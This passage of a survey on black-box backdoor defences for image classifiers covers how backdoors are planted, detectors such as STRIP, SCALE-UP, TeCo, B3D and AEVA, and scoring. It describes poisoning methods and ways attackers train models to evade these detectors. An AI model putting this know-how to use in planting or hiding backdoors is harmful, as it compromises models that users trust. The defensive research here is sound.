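# Black-box backdoor defences for image classifiers and their staged designs

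## Backdoors in image classifiers and what an outside defender can see

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network labels a set of example images correctly. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has planted in a network. The backdoored network labels ordinary images about as accurately as an honestly trained one, but when an image contains a particular pattern or alteration, called the trigger, it returns a label the attacker chose in advance, called the target label.

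*Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) notes that most published defences need access to the model to prune its weights, fine-tune it or control its training from the start. A black-box defence uses none of the protected model's weights, gradients, internal activations or training data. The defender can change the model's input images and sometimes also study its outputs. The term "black-box" therefore covers defences with different levels of access.

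### How an attacker plants a backdoor

BadNets is one of the two attacks that defence papers test against most often, according to *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 such papers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) began with small greyscale images of handwritten digits and an ordinary network that classifies 99.5% of them correctly. They copied a random share of the training images and lit up a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, where the originals are always dark. They gave the copies the wrong label they wanted, added them to the training set and retrained the network. Training settles on weights that respond to the pixel only because it predicts the wrong label very reliably in the poisoned data.

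The attack experiments covered all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for the network without a backdoor, and in some cases slightly lower. On images containing the trigger, the backdoored networks failed to output the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

The same method worked on a network that finds and labels US traffic signs. As the trigger, Gu and colleagues pasted a picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note, onto signs in the training images. They relabelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The three resulting networks labelled 90% to 94% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs, while their average accuracy on clean signs stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. They then stuck a real yellow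 Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Ordinary testing does not catch a backdoor. A careful customer tests a new model on images it was not trained on and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. Those images contain no triggers, so a backdoored model passes. The customer would have to guess the attacker's trigger to add it to the test images, and it could be almost anything.

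Gu and colleagues picture a backdoored network as two networks side by side, one that labels the image and one that only looks for the trigger, with a final step that overrides the label if the trigger is present. Poisoned training combines both jobs in a single network. In one of the digit networks, they found first-layer filters that respond to the trigger and to little else. Looking for such traces requires access to the weights, which a black-box defender does not have.

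Poisoning the training images is only one way to install a backdoor. A malicious trainer can also change the training settings or write the weights directly, and Abad and colleagues add tampered training code to the list. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who publish a compromised pre-trained network for others to build on, and attacks that install a backdoor by flipping a single bit in the stored weights. Backdoors can also survive later training. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. The route matters little to a defender who can only send images to the network, because they have to counter the same behaviour in each case.

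That behaviour has a compact description. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for a clean image and $y$ for its true label. Let $\Delta$ be the trigger, $r$ the operation that puts the trigger into an image, and $y_t$ the target label. A backdoored classifier then satisfies

$$f(x) = y \qquad \text{but} \qquad f(r(x,\Delta)) = y_t .$$

The defender does not know $\Delta$, $r$ or $y_t$, or which incoming images carry the trigger. Some attacks have no single target label. In one of the digit experiments, the classifier labelled every triggered digit as the next digit up, so $y_t$ depended on $y$.

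### Three families of trigger

Attacks differ mostly in $r$. *BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts triggers into three families by how severely they alter the part of the image they touch.

Patch triggers replace the pixels of a small region, as BadNets does. If $m$ is a mask that equals 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel, then

$$r(x,\Delta) = x \odot (1-m) + \Delta \odot m .$$

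The patch completely replaces the pixels beneath it and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Li and colleagues test a 3×3 grid on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, so their trigger covers only 9 of 1,024 pixels. Miah and Bi use a 6×6 patch for the same attack.

Overlay triggers mix a pattern faintly into the whole picture:

$$r(x,\Delta) = (1-w)\,x + w\,\Delta ,$$

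with a small weight $w$. The standard example is the Blended attack, which Li and colleagues run with a Hello Kitty image at $w = 0.2$. A pixel of brightness 200 that lies under a trigger pixel of brightness 50 comes out at 170. Almost every pixel shifts a little, and no region is cleanly foreign. The SIG attack belongs here too. It overlays a sine wave, and its attacker leaves the training labels alone, adding the wave only to images that already belong to the target class. A person checking the training labels for mistakes would find none.

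Near-invisible triggers change an image in ways that people hardly notice. WaNet warps the image very slightly, and BPP rounds its colours to fewer levels. Neither adds an object to find or a pattern to subtract, though Li and colleagues argue that a little added noise can break triggers of this kind.

How visible a trigger seems depends on the measure. *SampDetox* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) scored each trigger by how much it changes the structure of the whole image, with 0 meaning no change. WaNet scored 0.005 and SIG 0.185, much as one would expect. But BadNets, an obvious patch, scored 0.052, which is lower than the 0.067 for Blended, a faint overlay. Li and colleagues object to the whole-image measure because a patch hardly affects the picture overall yet wipes out whatever it covers. The choice of measure affects any defence that treats an image more or less strongly depending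 on how visible the trigger seems.

A few backdoors fit none of the three families. Li and colleagues tested their defence on one in which the attacker had trained the network to mislabel any green car, and the defence failed. The trigger is the car's own colour, so there is no foreign pattern to find or trigger-free original image to restore.

### Why customers of a hosted service have so few options

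In the BadNets scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a network and receives the weights, so the customer can inspect them. Many users of image classifiers are now in a weaker position because they never receive the model. They send an image to a company's server and get a prediction back, an arrangement called machine learning as a service.

The provider treats the model as its property and keeps the weights private. It may also be the source of the backdoor. Li and colleagues list a provider that plants a backdoor on purpose, one that unknowingly trains on poisoned data from a third party, and outsiders who insert a backdoor through requests to delete training data. An honest provider could run white-box defences on its own model, but the customer would have to trust its claim that they worked. The customer cannot prune or fine-tune the model or clean its training set, but can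 choose which images to send, whether to alter them first, and how far to trust the returned label.

### Levels of access

At minimum, a defender has only the incoming image. *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents ZIP, a defence designed for this case. It needs no information from inside the protected model and no knowledge of which images are clean. SampDetox also alters each image without consulting the classifier, so both defences are query-free. However, both rely on a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise step by step. To test SampDetox beyond CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues trained new diffusion models for each dataset. A defence that uses only the incoming image when it runs may therefore have needed a good deal of similar data beforehand.

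At the next level up, the defender also has proxy data, which are clean images similar to the task's own. BDFirewall works at this level. It assumes a small clean dataset, pastes artificial triggers onto those images, and trains its own networks to find and remove the triggers. It rules out test queries to the protected model on the grounds that each one takes computing time and the customer has to pay for it.

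A defender who can see the returned label can test how it responds to changes in the image. Lite-BD alters an image, sends it to the classifier and checks whether the label has changed. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reconstructs one region of the image at a time and makes the same check. A changed label suggests that the prediction depended on the altered part. Altering an essential part of the real object would also change the label, so the method excludes large regions from the search.

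A classifier computes a probability for every class, and its label is the class with the highest one. Some services return these probabilities, and a defender who receives all of them learns much more per query than from the label alone. If an alteration lowers the probability of "speed limit" from 0.99 to 0.60, the label stays the same, but the probabilities show that the alteration had an effect.

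The last kind of access is to the model's weights, which allows white-box defence. Abbasi and colleagues treat access to the training data as a separate question, because a person who downloads a published model gets every weight but often none of the training images.

These levels run roughly from less to more demanding, but a higher level does not always include the requirements of the lower ones. BDFirewall needs data but no queries, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's defence, TRIM, needs queries but no data. Which is easier to use depends on the customer. A firm that photographs road signs has clean pictures of them, but may care a great deal about doubling or tripling its bill for predictions. Someone who wants a label for a single odd photograph may have no clean pictures, but is less likely to mind paying for a few more predictions.

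Papers call nearly all of this "black-box", but they disagree about what the term covers. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy class access to validation data and surrogate models as "gray-box", so BDFirewall would not count as black-box under their definition. In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) object that BDFirewall needs clean images to set its thresholds, which they consider impractical in "strict" black-box settings. Their own defence assumes a trusted image-tagging model and a large pre-trained image generator. *ODPure* (2026), a defence for object detectors, also claims "strict black-box access", though its defender receives bounding boxes and class scores. Li and colleagues describe their ban on queries as the "stricter" condition. Abad and colleagues define black-box access as sending inputs and observing outputs, but they assume that the defender has a set of clean images at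 every level of access, and call this standard in the literature.

A black-box defence has no access to the model's weights, but the term implies little else. Two such defences may have had quite different resources, so comparing them means little without knowing what each was allowed to use.

### Judging a model, flagging an image, purifying an image

Black-box defences also differ in what they try to deliver. Yang and colleagues divide them into model detection, sample detection and sample purification.

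Judging a model means deciding whether a classifier contains a backdoor. If the model is judged to have one, the customer can stop using the service, which solves the problem when there is another service to switch to. Flagging checks one image at a time for a trigger. The usual measures are the share of triggered images it catches and the share of clean images it flags by mistake.

Purification alters the image so that the trigger stops working but the true content stays recognisable. The backdoored classifier stays in use and, if purification succeeds, gives the right label. In the notation above, the defender wants an operation $P$ such that $f(P(r(x,\Delta))) = y$ and $f(P(x))$ remains $y$ for clean images.

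People who build purifiers tend to dismiss the other two aims. Yang and colleagues say that discarding suspicious models and images makes the classifier much less useful, and Yu and colleagues say that a flagged image can no longer be used for its intended task. For example, a car that flags a picture of a stop sign as suspicious still has to identify the sign. But flagging is enough wherever a person can look at the image or the system can refuse the request, as at a door with a face scanner and a guard. Flagging also leaves clean images unaltered, whereas a purifier that cannot tell clean images from triggered ones has to alter all of them, and nearly all images in normal use are clean.

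Some defences combine the two. If none of Lite-BD's alterations changes the label, it treats the image as clean and passes on the original.

### Three numbers for a purifier

Researchers usually score purification with three rates, all measured after the defence has processed the images:

- Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of clean images that the classifier labels correctly.
- Poisoned accuracy (PA) is the share of triggered images that receive their true label. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a widely used test suite, calls this robust accuracy.
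- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that still receive the target label.

Suppose a defender has 1,000 clean images and 1,000 triggered ones, and that none of the triggered images truly belongs to the target class. Without a defence, the classifier labels 940 of the clean images correctly. It gives 990 of the triggered images the target label, 8 their true label and 2 some other wrong label. The defender then tries two purifiers, one that only adds heavy noise and one that adds noise and then repairs the image.

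| | CA | PA | ASR | Triggered images with some other wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.0% | 0.8% | 99.0% | 0.2% |
| Heavy noise only | 56.0% | 30.0% | 1.0% | 69.0% |
| Noise and repair | 88.0% | 84.0% | 4.0% | 12.0% |

Heavy noise gives the lowest attack success rate (ASR), but it is nearly useless as a defence. Of the 1,000 triggered images, 690 no longer receive the target label but receive another wrong one, and the classifier now mislabels almost half of the clean images. ASR measures only one kind of error, so anything that scatters the predictions will reduce it. If a defender replaced every incoming image with the same grey square, ASR would fall to zero unless the network happened to give grey squares the target label.

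The invented figures are close to published ones. Li and colleagues tested a version of BDFirewall that adds noise without removing it. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, it reached an ASR of 0.17% and a PA of 29.93%, while the full defence had a higher ASR of 2.38% but a PA of 84.73%. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern against the Label Consistent attack. Noise alone gave an ASR of 1.07% and a PA of 28.04%, while their complete method gave 1.55% and 74.36%. Shi and colleagues say they include a repair step because classifying the transformed image directly lowers clean accuracy along with ASR.

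Miah and Bi report a more extreme case with ShrinkPad, an older defence that shrinks the image and pads the border. On CIFAR-10, it cut the ASR of SIG to 0.1%, with a PA of 36.1%. On a dataset of German traffic signs, it cut the ASR of the Blended attack from 99.7% to 0.7%, but it did so by breaking the classifier, as PA and CA were both 5.5%.

Many papers on backdoor defences omit attack success rate (ASR) or clean accuracy. In the survey by Abad and colleagues, about 65% of defence papers from AI conferences report ASR and about 48% report clean accuracy. For security conferences, the figures are about 80% and 39%.

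The rates need careful reading even when a paper reports all three. In the example, PA and ASR cannot add up to more than 100%, because no image can be classified as both its true label and a wrong one. Yet for an undefended classifier under BadNets, Yang and colleagues list a PA of 10.18% and an ASR of 99.97%. The most likely explanation is that their PA includes triggered images whose true label is the target label. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so a network that always returns the target label is correct about a tenth of the time. Their ASR appears to exclude those images, since it falls below 2% for several attacks once the defence is running, which could not happen if correctly classified images of the target class counted as successful attacks. If so, a PA of around 10% in their results means that the defence recovered practically nothing.

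## Flagging triggered images by how the predictions react

A defender can flag triggered images by measuring how the classifier's predictions change on altered copies of each image. Suppose a backdoored classifier labels a clean photograph of a ship "ship". That prediction depends on the hull, the water and the horizon, so heavy damage to the picture soon changes it. If the photograph carries a trigger patch and the classifier labels it "horse", the rest of the picture hardly matters, so the prediction should stay "horse" under damage that would change the clean photograph's label.

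STRIP and SCALE-UP flag images whose predictions vary too little under such changes. TeCo flags images whose predicted labels are much more stable under some kinds of corruption than under others.

### STRIP: blending in other images

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) blend many copies of the incoming image, each with a different clean image that the defender has kept aside. In their demonstration, a backdoored digit classifier's predictions varied when they blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn. When they added the trigger, a small square in the corner, and repeated the blends, the classifier predicted the target label, 7, every time.

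The score is the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of how undecided the classifier is. With $N$ blended copies and $M$ classes, and with $y_{n,i}$ for the probability that the classifier gives class $i$ on copy $n$,

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i} .$$

A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, and one split 99 to 1 has about 0.08 bits. STRIP flags the image if $H$ falls below a threshold. The formula does not quite match the demonstration, because it measures the uncertainty within each prediction and ignores whether the labels differ between blended copies. A clean image would also have a low $H$ if the model classified its blended copies confidently but differently. This seems to have been rare in the tests, where clean photographs from CIFAR-10 averaged about 1 bit.

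The defender needs clean images and the model's full set of class probabilities. Gao and colleagues use the clean images to set the threshold, assuming that their entropies follow a normal distribution and choosing the value that gives the false-alarm rate the defender will accept. For one CIFAR-10 model, the clean entropies had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. A 1% false-alarm rate puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at about 0.27, close to the 0.28 they used.

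With 100 blends per image, STRIP missed none of the 2,000 triggered images in each of its main tests on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, even at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. On handwritten digits with the small square, it missed 1.85% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also detected large triggers. It perfectly separated clean images from images under a faint Hello Kitty overlay, but the margin was small, with the lowest clean entropy at 0.0035 and the highest triggered entropy at 0.0024.

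### SCALE-UP: multiplying the pixel values

Many services return only a label, which rules out STRIP. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, work with labels alone. They multiply every pixel value by a set of numbers, for example 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and cut off anything above the maximum brightness. Their score, scaled prediction consistency (SPC), is the share of brightened copies that keep the original label:

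$$\mathrm{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S} \mathbb{1}\{f(n \cdot x) = f(x)\},$$

where $S$ is the set of multipliers and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two labels agree and 0 if they do not. SCALE-UP flags the image if the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

To see how this works, put brightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A dark grey pixel of 0.1 becomes 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at the first four multipliers and reaches white at 11. A mid-grey pixel of 0.4 is already white at 3. The picture bleaches until only its darkest parts remain. Take the clean ship, with invented answers:

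| Multiplier | Clean ship, originally "ship" | Ship with trigger, originally "horse" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ship | horse |
| 5 | aeroplane | horse |
| 7 | aeroplane | horse |
| 9 | bird | horse |
| 11 | bird | ship |
| Score | 1/5 = 0.2 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

With a threshold of 0.5, SCALE-UP passes the clean photograph and flags the triggered one.

Scaling would leave a patch of pure black and white pixels unchanged, because black stays at zero and white is already at the maximum. This can only partly explain why SCALE-UP works, since it also catches triggers with no such pixels. Guo and colleagues prove that the target label persists under scaling, but their proof models the network as a kernel regression, a simpler kind of predictor, and covers the limit in which poisoned training images become as numerous as clean ones. Their attacks poisoned only 5% to 10% of the training data, so the experiments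 are stronger evidence than the theorem.

They report results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, with no clean images available to SCALE-UP, they found:

| Attack | Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | 0.989 | 0.971 |
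| Label Consistent | patch, with correct training labels | 0.941 | 0.947 |
| PhysicalBA | patch that varies in place and appearance | 0.971 | 0.969 |
| TUAP | perturbation of the whole image, with correct training labels | 0.671 | 0.816 |
| WaNet | slight warp | 0.475 | 0.918 |
| ISSBA | near-invisible pattern that differs between images | 0.498 | 0.945 |

STRIP detects patch triggers as well as SCALE-UP does but fails on the last two attacks. The averages were similar on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, at 0.745 for STRIP and 0.905 for SCALE-UP.

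### TeCo: comparing different kinds of damage

TeCo detects triggered images without requiring the trigger to withstand image damage. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) observed that backdoored classifiers lose accuracy on clean images at a similar rate under noise, blur, compression and other kinds of damage. On triggered images, the classifiers keep predicting the target label under some kinds of damage but quickly stop under others.

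TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at severities 1 to 5, and records the severity at which the label first changes, or 6 if it never does. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers. With only five corruptions, a clean image might give 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3, a standard deviation of 0.4, while a triggered image might give 1, 6, 6, 2 and 6, a standard deviation of 2.2. An image whose label never changed would score 0, so TeCo would pass it, although SCALE-UP would rate it as most suspicious.

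Like SCALE-UP, TeCo uses only labels. Liu and colleagues tested it on seven attacks, five datasets and four network architectures, with an average AUROC of 0.943. Its lowest AUROC was 0.682, for BadNets on a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. STRIP did poorly in the same tests. On CIFAR-10 with a residual network it averaged 0.584, and against the Input-aware attack, which generates a separate trigger for each image, it scored 0.283. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means triggered images usually had higher entropy than clean ones.

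Detection is less accurate when no clean images are available to set the threshold. For that case, Liu and colleagues suggest flagging every image that scores above 1. This rule sorted about 79% of images correctly in a test set with nearly equal numbers of clean and triggered images. Using ten clean images to set the threshold raised accuracy to about 90%.

All three methods multiply the number of predictions. STRIP with 100 blends needs 101 predictions per image, the SCALE-UP example needs 6, and TeCo needs up to 76, depending on how soon each corruption changes the label. Gao and colleagues found that ten blends were enough on traffic signs and took 6.1 milliseconds to generate and classify, compared with 4.6 for one ordinary prediction. Guo and colleagues report a slowdown of about 5%. These timings may understate the expense for other users, because both groups ran the network themselves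 and could feed it all the copies at once, whereas a customer who pays for each prediction has to pay for every copy.

### Fragile triggers and stable clean images

Blending and brightening work only if the trigger survives the change. Guo and colleagues replaced brightening with random noise of increasing strength, and the AUROC for WaNet on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.918 to 0.497. They suspect that the features of faint whole-image triggers are less robust. This fragility lets a purifier break a near-invisible trigger with a little noise, but it can also hide the trigger from a detector that looks for labels that stay the same when the image is altered.

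A trigger's effect can also depend on the rest of the image. Gao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 backdoor that works on seven of the ten classes. The trigger turned 98.2% of images from those classes into horses, but only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Blending in another photograph can therefore interfere with the backdoor. Gao and colleagues concluded that STRIP cannot reliably detect such triggers unless the defender already has some triggered images to compare. When Guo and colleagues tested a class-specific backdoor on CIFAR-10, STRIP scored 0.617 and SCALE-UP 0.971.

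SCALE-UP can also falsely flag clean images whose labels stay unusually stable when the images are brightened. This happens more often in some classes than in others. If the defender has about 100 clean images per class, SCALE-UP can adjust each image's score using the mean and standard deviation of scores for its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average AUROC only from 0.928 to 0.933. Guo and colleagues also warn that SCALE-UP may fail on simple tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and German traffic signs. They suspect that the network fits clean images in these tasks so tightly that brightening doesn't change their labels either.

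*TED++* (2025), which describes a detector that reads the network's layers, criticises SCALE-UP's dependence on a bounded pixel range, because a larger multiplier changes little once most of a picture is white. SCALE-UP's score is also coarse. With five multipliers it can take only six values, so if more than 1% of clean images get the highest score, no threshold can keep false alarms to 1% and still flag anything. *IDEA* (2026) had this problem when it adapted SCALE-UP to GUI agents, which operate software through its screens. For every model tested, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate was the maximum score, and SCALE-UP flagged nothing. A respectable AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over all thresholds, including impractical ones.

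In *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing* (2024), Guan, Liang and He reported that TeCo cannot tell triggered from clean images on some architectures, such as VGG, an older convolutional design that Liu and colleagues had not tested. Guan and colleagues used the images TeCo flagged to decide which neurons to remove from the model. On a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, this repair left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 1.55%. On VGG19 the average was 65.59%, including 84.97% for BadNets, although the ASR for WaNet still fell to 1.38%. These figures measure the repaired model, not the accuracy of TeCo's flags. But the same repair left an ASR of only 2.64% on VGG19 when a detector that reads activations chose the images, so TeCo's selection was probably the problem. Customers of a hosted service usually cannot find out which architecture it uses.

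SCALE-UP's performance also varies with the architecture, though less. On Tiny ImageNet, its AUROC against ISSBA was 0.948 with a residual network and 0.767 with VGG-19.

### Attackers who train against the detector

An attacker who controls training can teach the network to behave normally when the detector alters a triggered image. Gao and colleagues did this against STRIP by blending triggered images with clean ones, giving the blends random labels and adding them to the training set. The entropies of clean and triggered images became similar, while the attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time. But the entropies of clean images were now above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, where about 1 would be normal. A defender who checks these entropies before trusting the threshold would notice this.

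Guo and colleagues trained a BadNets model to stop predicting the target label when a triggered image was brightened. This reduced SCALE-UP's AUROC to 0.467, but small amounts of random noise disabled the trigger in this model. A defender would have to add that noise separately.

Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker can evade TeCo only by giving up a working backdoor. Their BadNets results support this. Training against TeCo cut the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.675 in the mildest version, but it also cut ASR from 95% to 30%. But with SSBA, another attack with a separate near-invisible pattern for each image, TeCo's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.868 to 0.591, while the attack still succeeded 91.7% of the time and clean accuracy fell by only about three percentage points. The same attack failed to evade TeCo on German traffic signs and on CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph collection with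 100 classes, where AUROC stayed near 0.91. An attacker can test whether a model evades TeCo before releasing it and keep a version that works.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

*BBCaL*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, also uses only predicted labels, but it progressively alters the image to build what it calls counterfactual samples and checks how consistent the predictions remain. It analyses triggers that are the same in every image separately from those made for each image, on which STRIP fails. It also aims to use less computation than earlier methods.

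*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) presents TRACE, which tests for both kinds of abnormal reaction in models that find and label many objects in one picture. The paper found that triggered images give steadier results than clean ones when the background changes, but less steady results when the foreground information changes. TRACE makes both changes and measures how much the confidence in each object varies. The paper reports an AUROC 30% better than that of earlier defences, but TRACE needs the model's confidence values.

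*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states the same idea more generally for speech models. A trigger can make a label too stable under changes that destroy the content and too fragile under changes that preserve it. STEP measures both reactions from labels alone and compares them with those of clean recordings. Its average AUROC over seven audio attacks was 0.979. The same approach would address the near-invisible image triggers that noise destroys, but the speech result does not establish that it works for images.

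TRIM, the 2026 defence by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, tests one region of the image at a time, so a changed label also shows which region to repair.

*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapted two of the older scores, STRIP and TeCo, to segmentation models, which label every pixel, and found both ineffective. The older scores are still common baselines for whole-image classification. For example, *DetectViT* (2026), a detector for vision transformers, uses TeCo and SCALE-UP as baselines. DetectViT's own method reads the model's attention weights, and *IBD-PSC* (2024) scales the model's parameters instead of the pixels. An outside customer can't use either method, because both need access to the model's internals.

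### What a flag gives the user

False alarms matter more in deployment than in these experiments, which mostly use about as many triggered images as clean ones. At the thresholds that gave the best balance of errors on CIFAR-10 with a residual network, TeCo missed about 4% of triggered images and flagged about 12% of clean ones. If 10 images in 10,000 carried a trigger, those rates would produce roughly 1,200 false alarms and 10 correct ones. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms. A guard checking people at a face scanner might accept that, but a service that rejects flagged images without human review would turn away many honest users.

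A correct flag also implies that the model has a backdoor. Gao and colleagues point out that a backdoor is very likely when predictions stay constant under heavy blending, so a customer who collects several convincing flags has grounds to stop using the service. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method filters inputs but does not remove the backdoor or recover the trigger. Guan and colleagues could use flagged images to repair the model only because they had access to its neurons. A customer without that access can reject the image or pass it to a person. For the ship with a patch in the corner, the flag means that "horse" is probably wrong, but it does not show that the correct label is "ship".

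## Checking a whole model through queries, and the proved limits

A customer who checks images one at a time learns about a backdoor only after an attacker has used it. An audit sends the model images the auditor chooses, to look for the backdoor before any triggered image arrives.

### B3D: searching for a trigger

When a model has a backdoor with a patch trigger, a small patch can move almost any image into the target class, while moving images into another class usually takes a much larger one. An auditor can look for this difference. Earlier white-box tools searched for the smallest such patch for each class, but they needed the model's gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input. In *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021) replaced the gradients with queries. Their method, B3D, needs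 the full set of class probabilities.

For each class $c$, B3D looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that minimise

$$\sum_{x} \ell\big(c,\, f(x\odot(1-m) + p\odot m)\big) + \lambda\,|m| .$$

The loss $\ell$ falls as the model becomes more confident that the patched image belongs to class $c$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises large masks. B3D keeps a probability that each pixel belongs to the mask and an average colour for each pixel of the pattern, and repeats these steps:

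1. Draw 50 random masks, paste the current pattern through each one onto a batch of clean images, and compute the loss from the model's answers.
2. Shift the mask probabilities towards the masks that gave a low loss.
3. Draw 50 slightly different patterns and adjust the colours in the same way.

Once the search has converged for every class, B3D compares the mask sizes. It reports a backdoor if one mask's size is a statistical outlier or is less than a quarter of the median.

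Each round takes 100 predictions per image in the batch. For illustration, 1,000 rounds with a batch of 32 images would take 3.2 million predictions for one class and 32 million for ten. A customer would pay for this only once per model, but few could afford it at ordinary prices. Dong and colleagues suggest that organisations could ask a third party to do the inspection.

In a test on 200 CIFAR-10 models, 150 of which had BadNets triggers of one to nine pixels, B3D was 97.5% accurate, with two false alarms and three misses. Its accuracy was 100% on German traffic-sign models and 96% on models trained on ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The CIFAR-10 test used 10,000 clean images, but a variant that makes its own images through queries was equally accurate with 1,000 synthetic ones.

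B3D was less accurate at naming the target class. Among 43 traffic-sign models with a single-pixel trigger, it reported only the target class in 10 and the target class plus others in the remaining 33. Some of the extra classes may also have working backdoors. Dong and colleagues examined one CIFAR-10 model with two reported classes and confirmed that both had a working backdoor, although the attacker had planted only one.

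A defender can also use a recovered trigger to flag images that carry it. Pasting the trigger onto an incoming image changes the class probabilities sharply if the image is clean, but very little if it already carries the trigger. This check takes one extra prediction per image. Its AUROC was 0.996 on CIFAR-10, 0.995 on traffic signs and 0.981 on ImageNet, compared with 0.933, 0.494 and 0.713 for STRIP in the same tests. STRIP's traffic-sign score is far below the near-perfect detection that Gao and colleagues reported on German signs.

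Penalising the size of the mask suits the search for small patch triggers. An overlay trigger covers the whole image, so the search can detect the backdoor only if a small patch happens to have the same effect. *DeBackdoor* (2025) also searches for triggers through queries, but uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck early. Its tests covered eight attacks and five model architectures.

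### AEVA: working from labels alone

When a service returns only labels, an auditor learns almost nothing by pasting a random patch onto a clean image, because the label rarely changes. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) solves this by working at the boundary between two classes, where tiny changes alter the label.

To test a candidate target label, AEVA takes a clean image from another class and blends it with an image of the candidate class until the model's label is about to change. It then tries 200 small random perturbations of the blended image. To estimate the gradient, it averages the perturbations, with a plus sign if the model returned the candidate label and a minus sign if it did not. AEVA uses these estimates to find a perturbation that moves the image into the candidate class with little total change.

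If the candidate is the target label of a patch trigger, much of this perturbation tends to fall on the few pixels where the trigger would go. AEVA therefore records the largest single value in each perturbation, called the adversarial peak. Guo and colleagues prove that the perturbation concentrates this way for two simpler kinds of model, in the limit of unlimited poisoned data, but the evidence for neural networks is experimental.

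One image is not enough to identify the target label, since about 47% of the peaks for that label on a CIFAR-10 model were no higher than those for other labels. If images behave independently, the chance that six images all give peaks this low is $0.47^6$, or about 1%. For each label, AEVA therefore takes the highest peak among 40 images from each of the other classes and adds these maxima. A label whose total is an outlier is the suspected target.

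The researchers trained 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for each dataset. AEVA correctly classified 91.7% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models and 95.4% of the clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 96.7% and 99.2%. The researchers counted a backdoored model as correct only if AEVA identified the target label and no other, which is a stricter criterion than B3D's.

The algorithm needs only 40 clean images per class, but it needs many queries. With ten classes, it runs 10 × 9 × 40 = 3,600 separate searches, and making one gradient estimate in every search takes 720,000 predictions in total. With the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, the total is about 318 million.

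On Tiny ImageNet, AEVA's accuracy was at least 71.7% for patches smaller than 14×14 pixels, but it could not identify the target label for larger ones. AEVA also works less well when a model has several target labels, because those labels are no longer outliers.

Guo and colleagues set faint overlays aside as impractical for an attacker, arguing that they make the model too sensitive to noise. In their test, slight noise changed the labels of 67.8% of clean images in models with a whole-image overlay trigger, compared with 0.2% in clean models. An auditor can measure this sensitivity with much less work than reconstructing a trigger.

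### CBD: a detector with a certificate

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) uses sensitivity to noise as the basis for a test with a mathematical guarantee. If a trigger makes only a small change to an image and still works under noise, then adding random noise to a clean image should sometimes produce the target label too.

For each class, CBD takes one image that the model labels correctly, makes 1,024 copies with random noise added, and records how often the model returns each label. It averages each label's share across the images and keeps the largest average, called the local dominant probability.

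If a model has four classes and noise never changes a label, each class receives a quarter of the answers and the score is 0.25. If class 4 is the target of a backdoor and noise changes the labels of images from the other three classes to the target 40% of the time, the average share for class 4 is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4 = 0.55.

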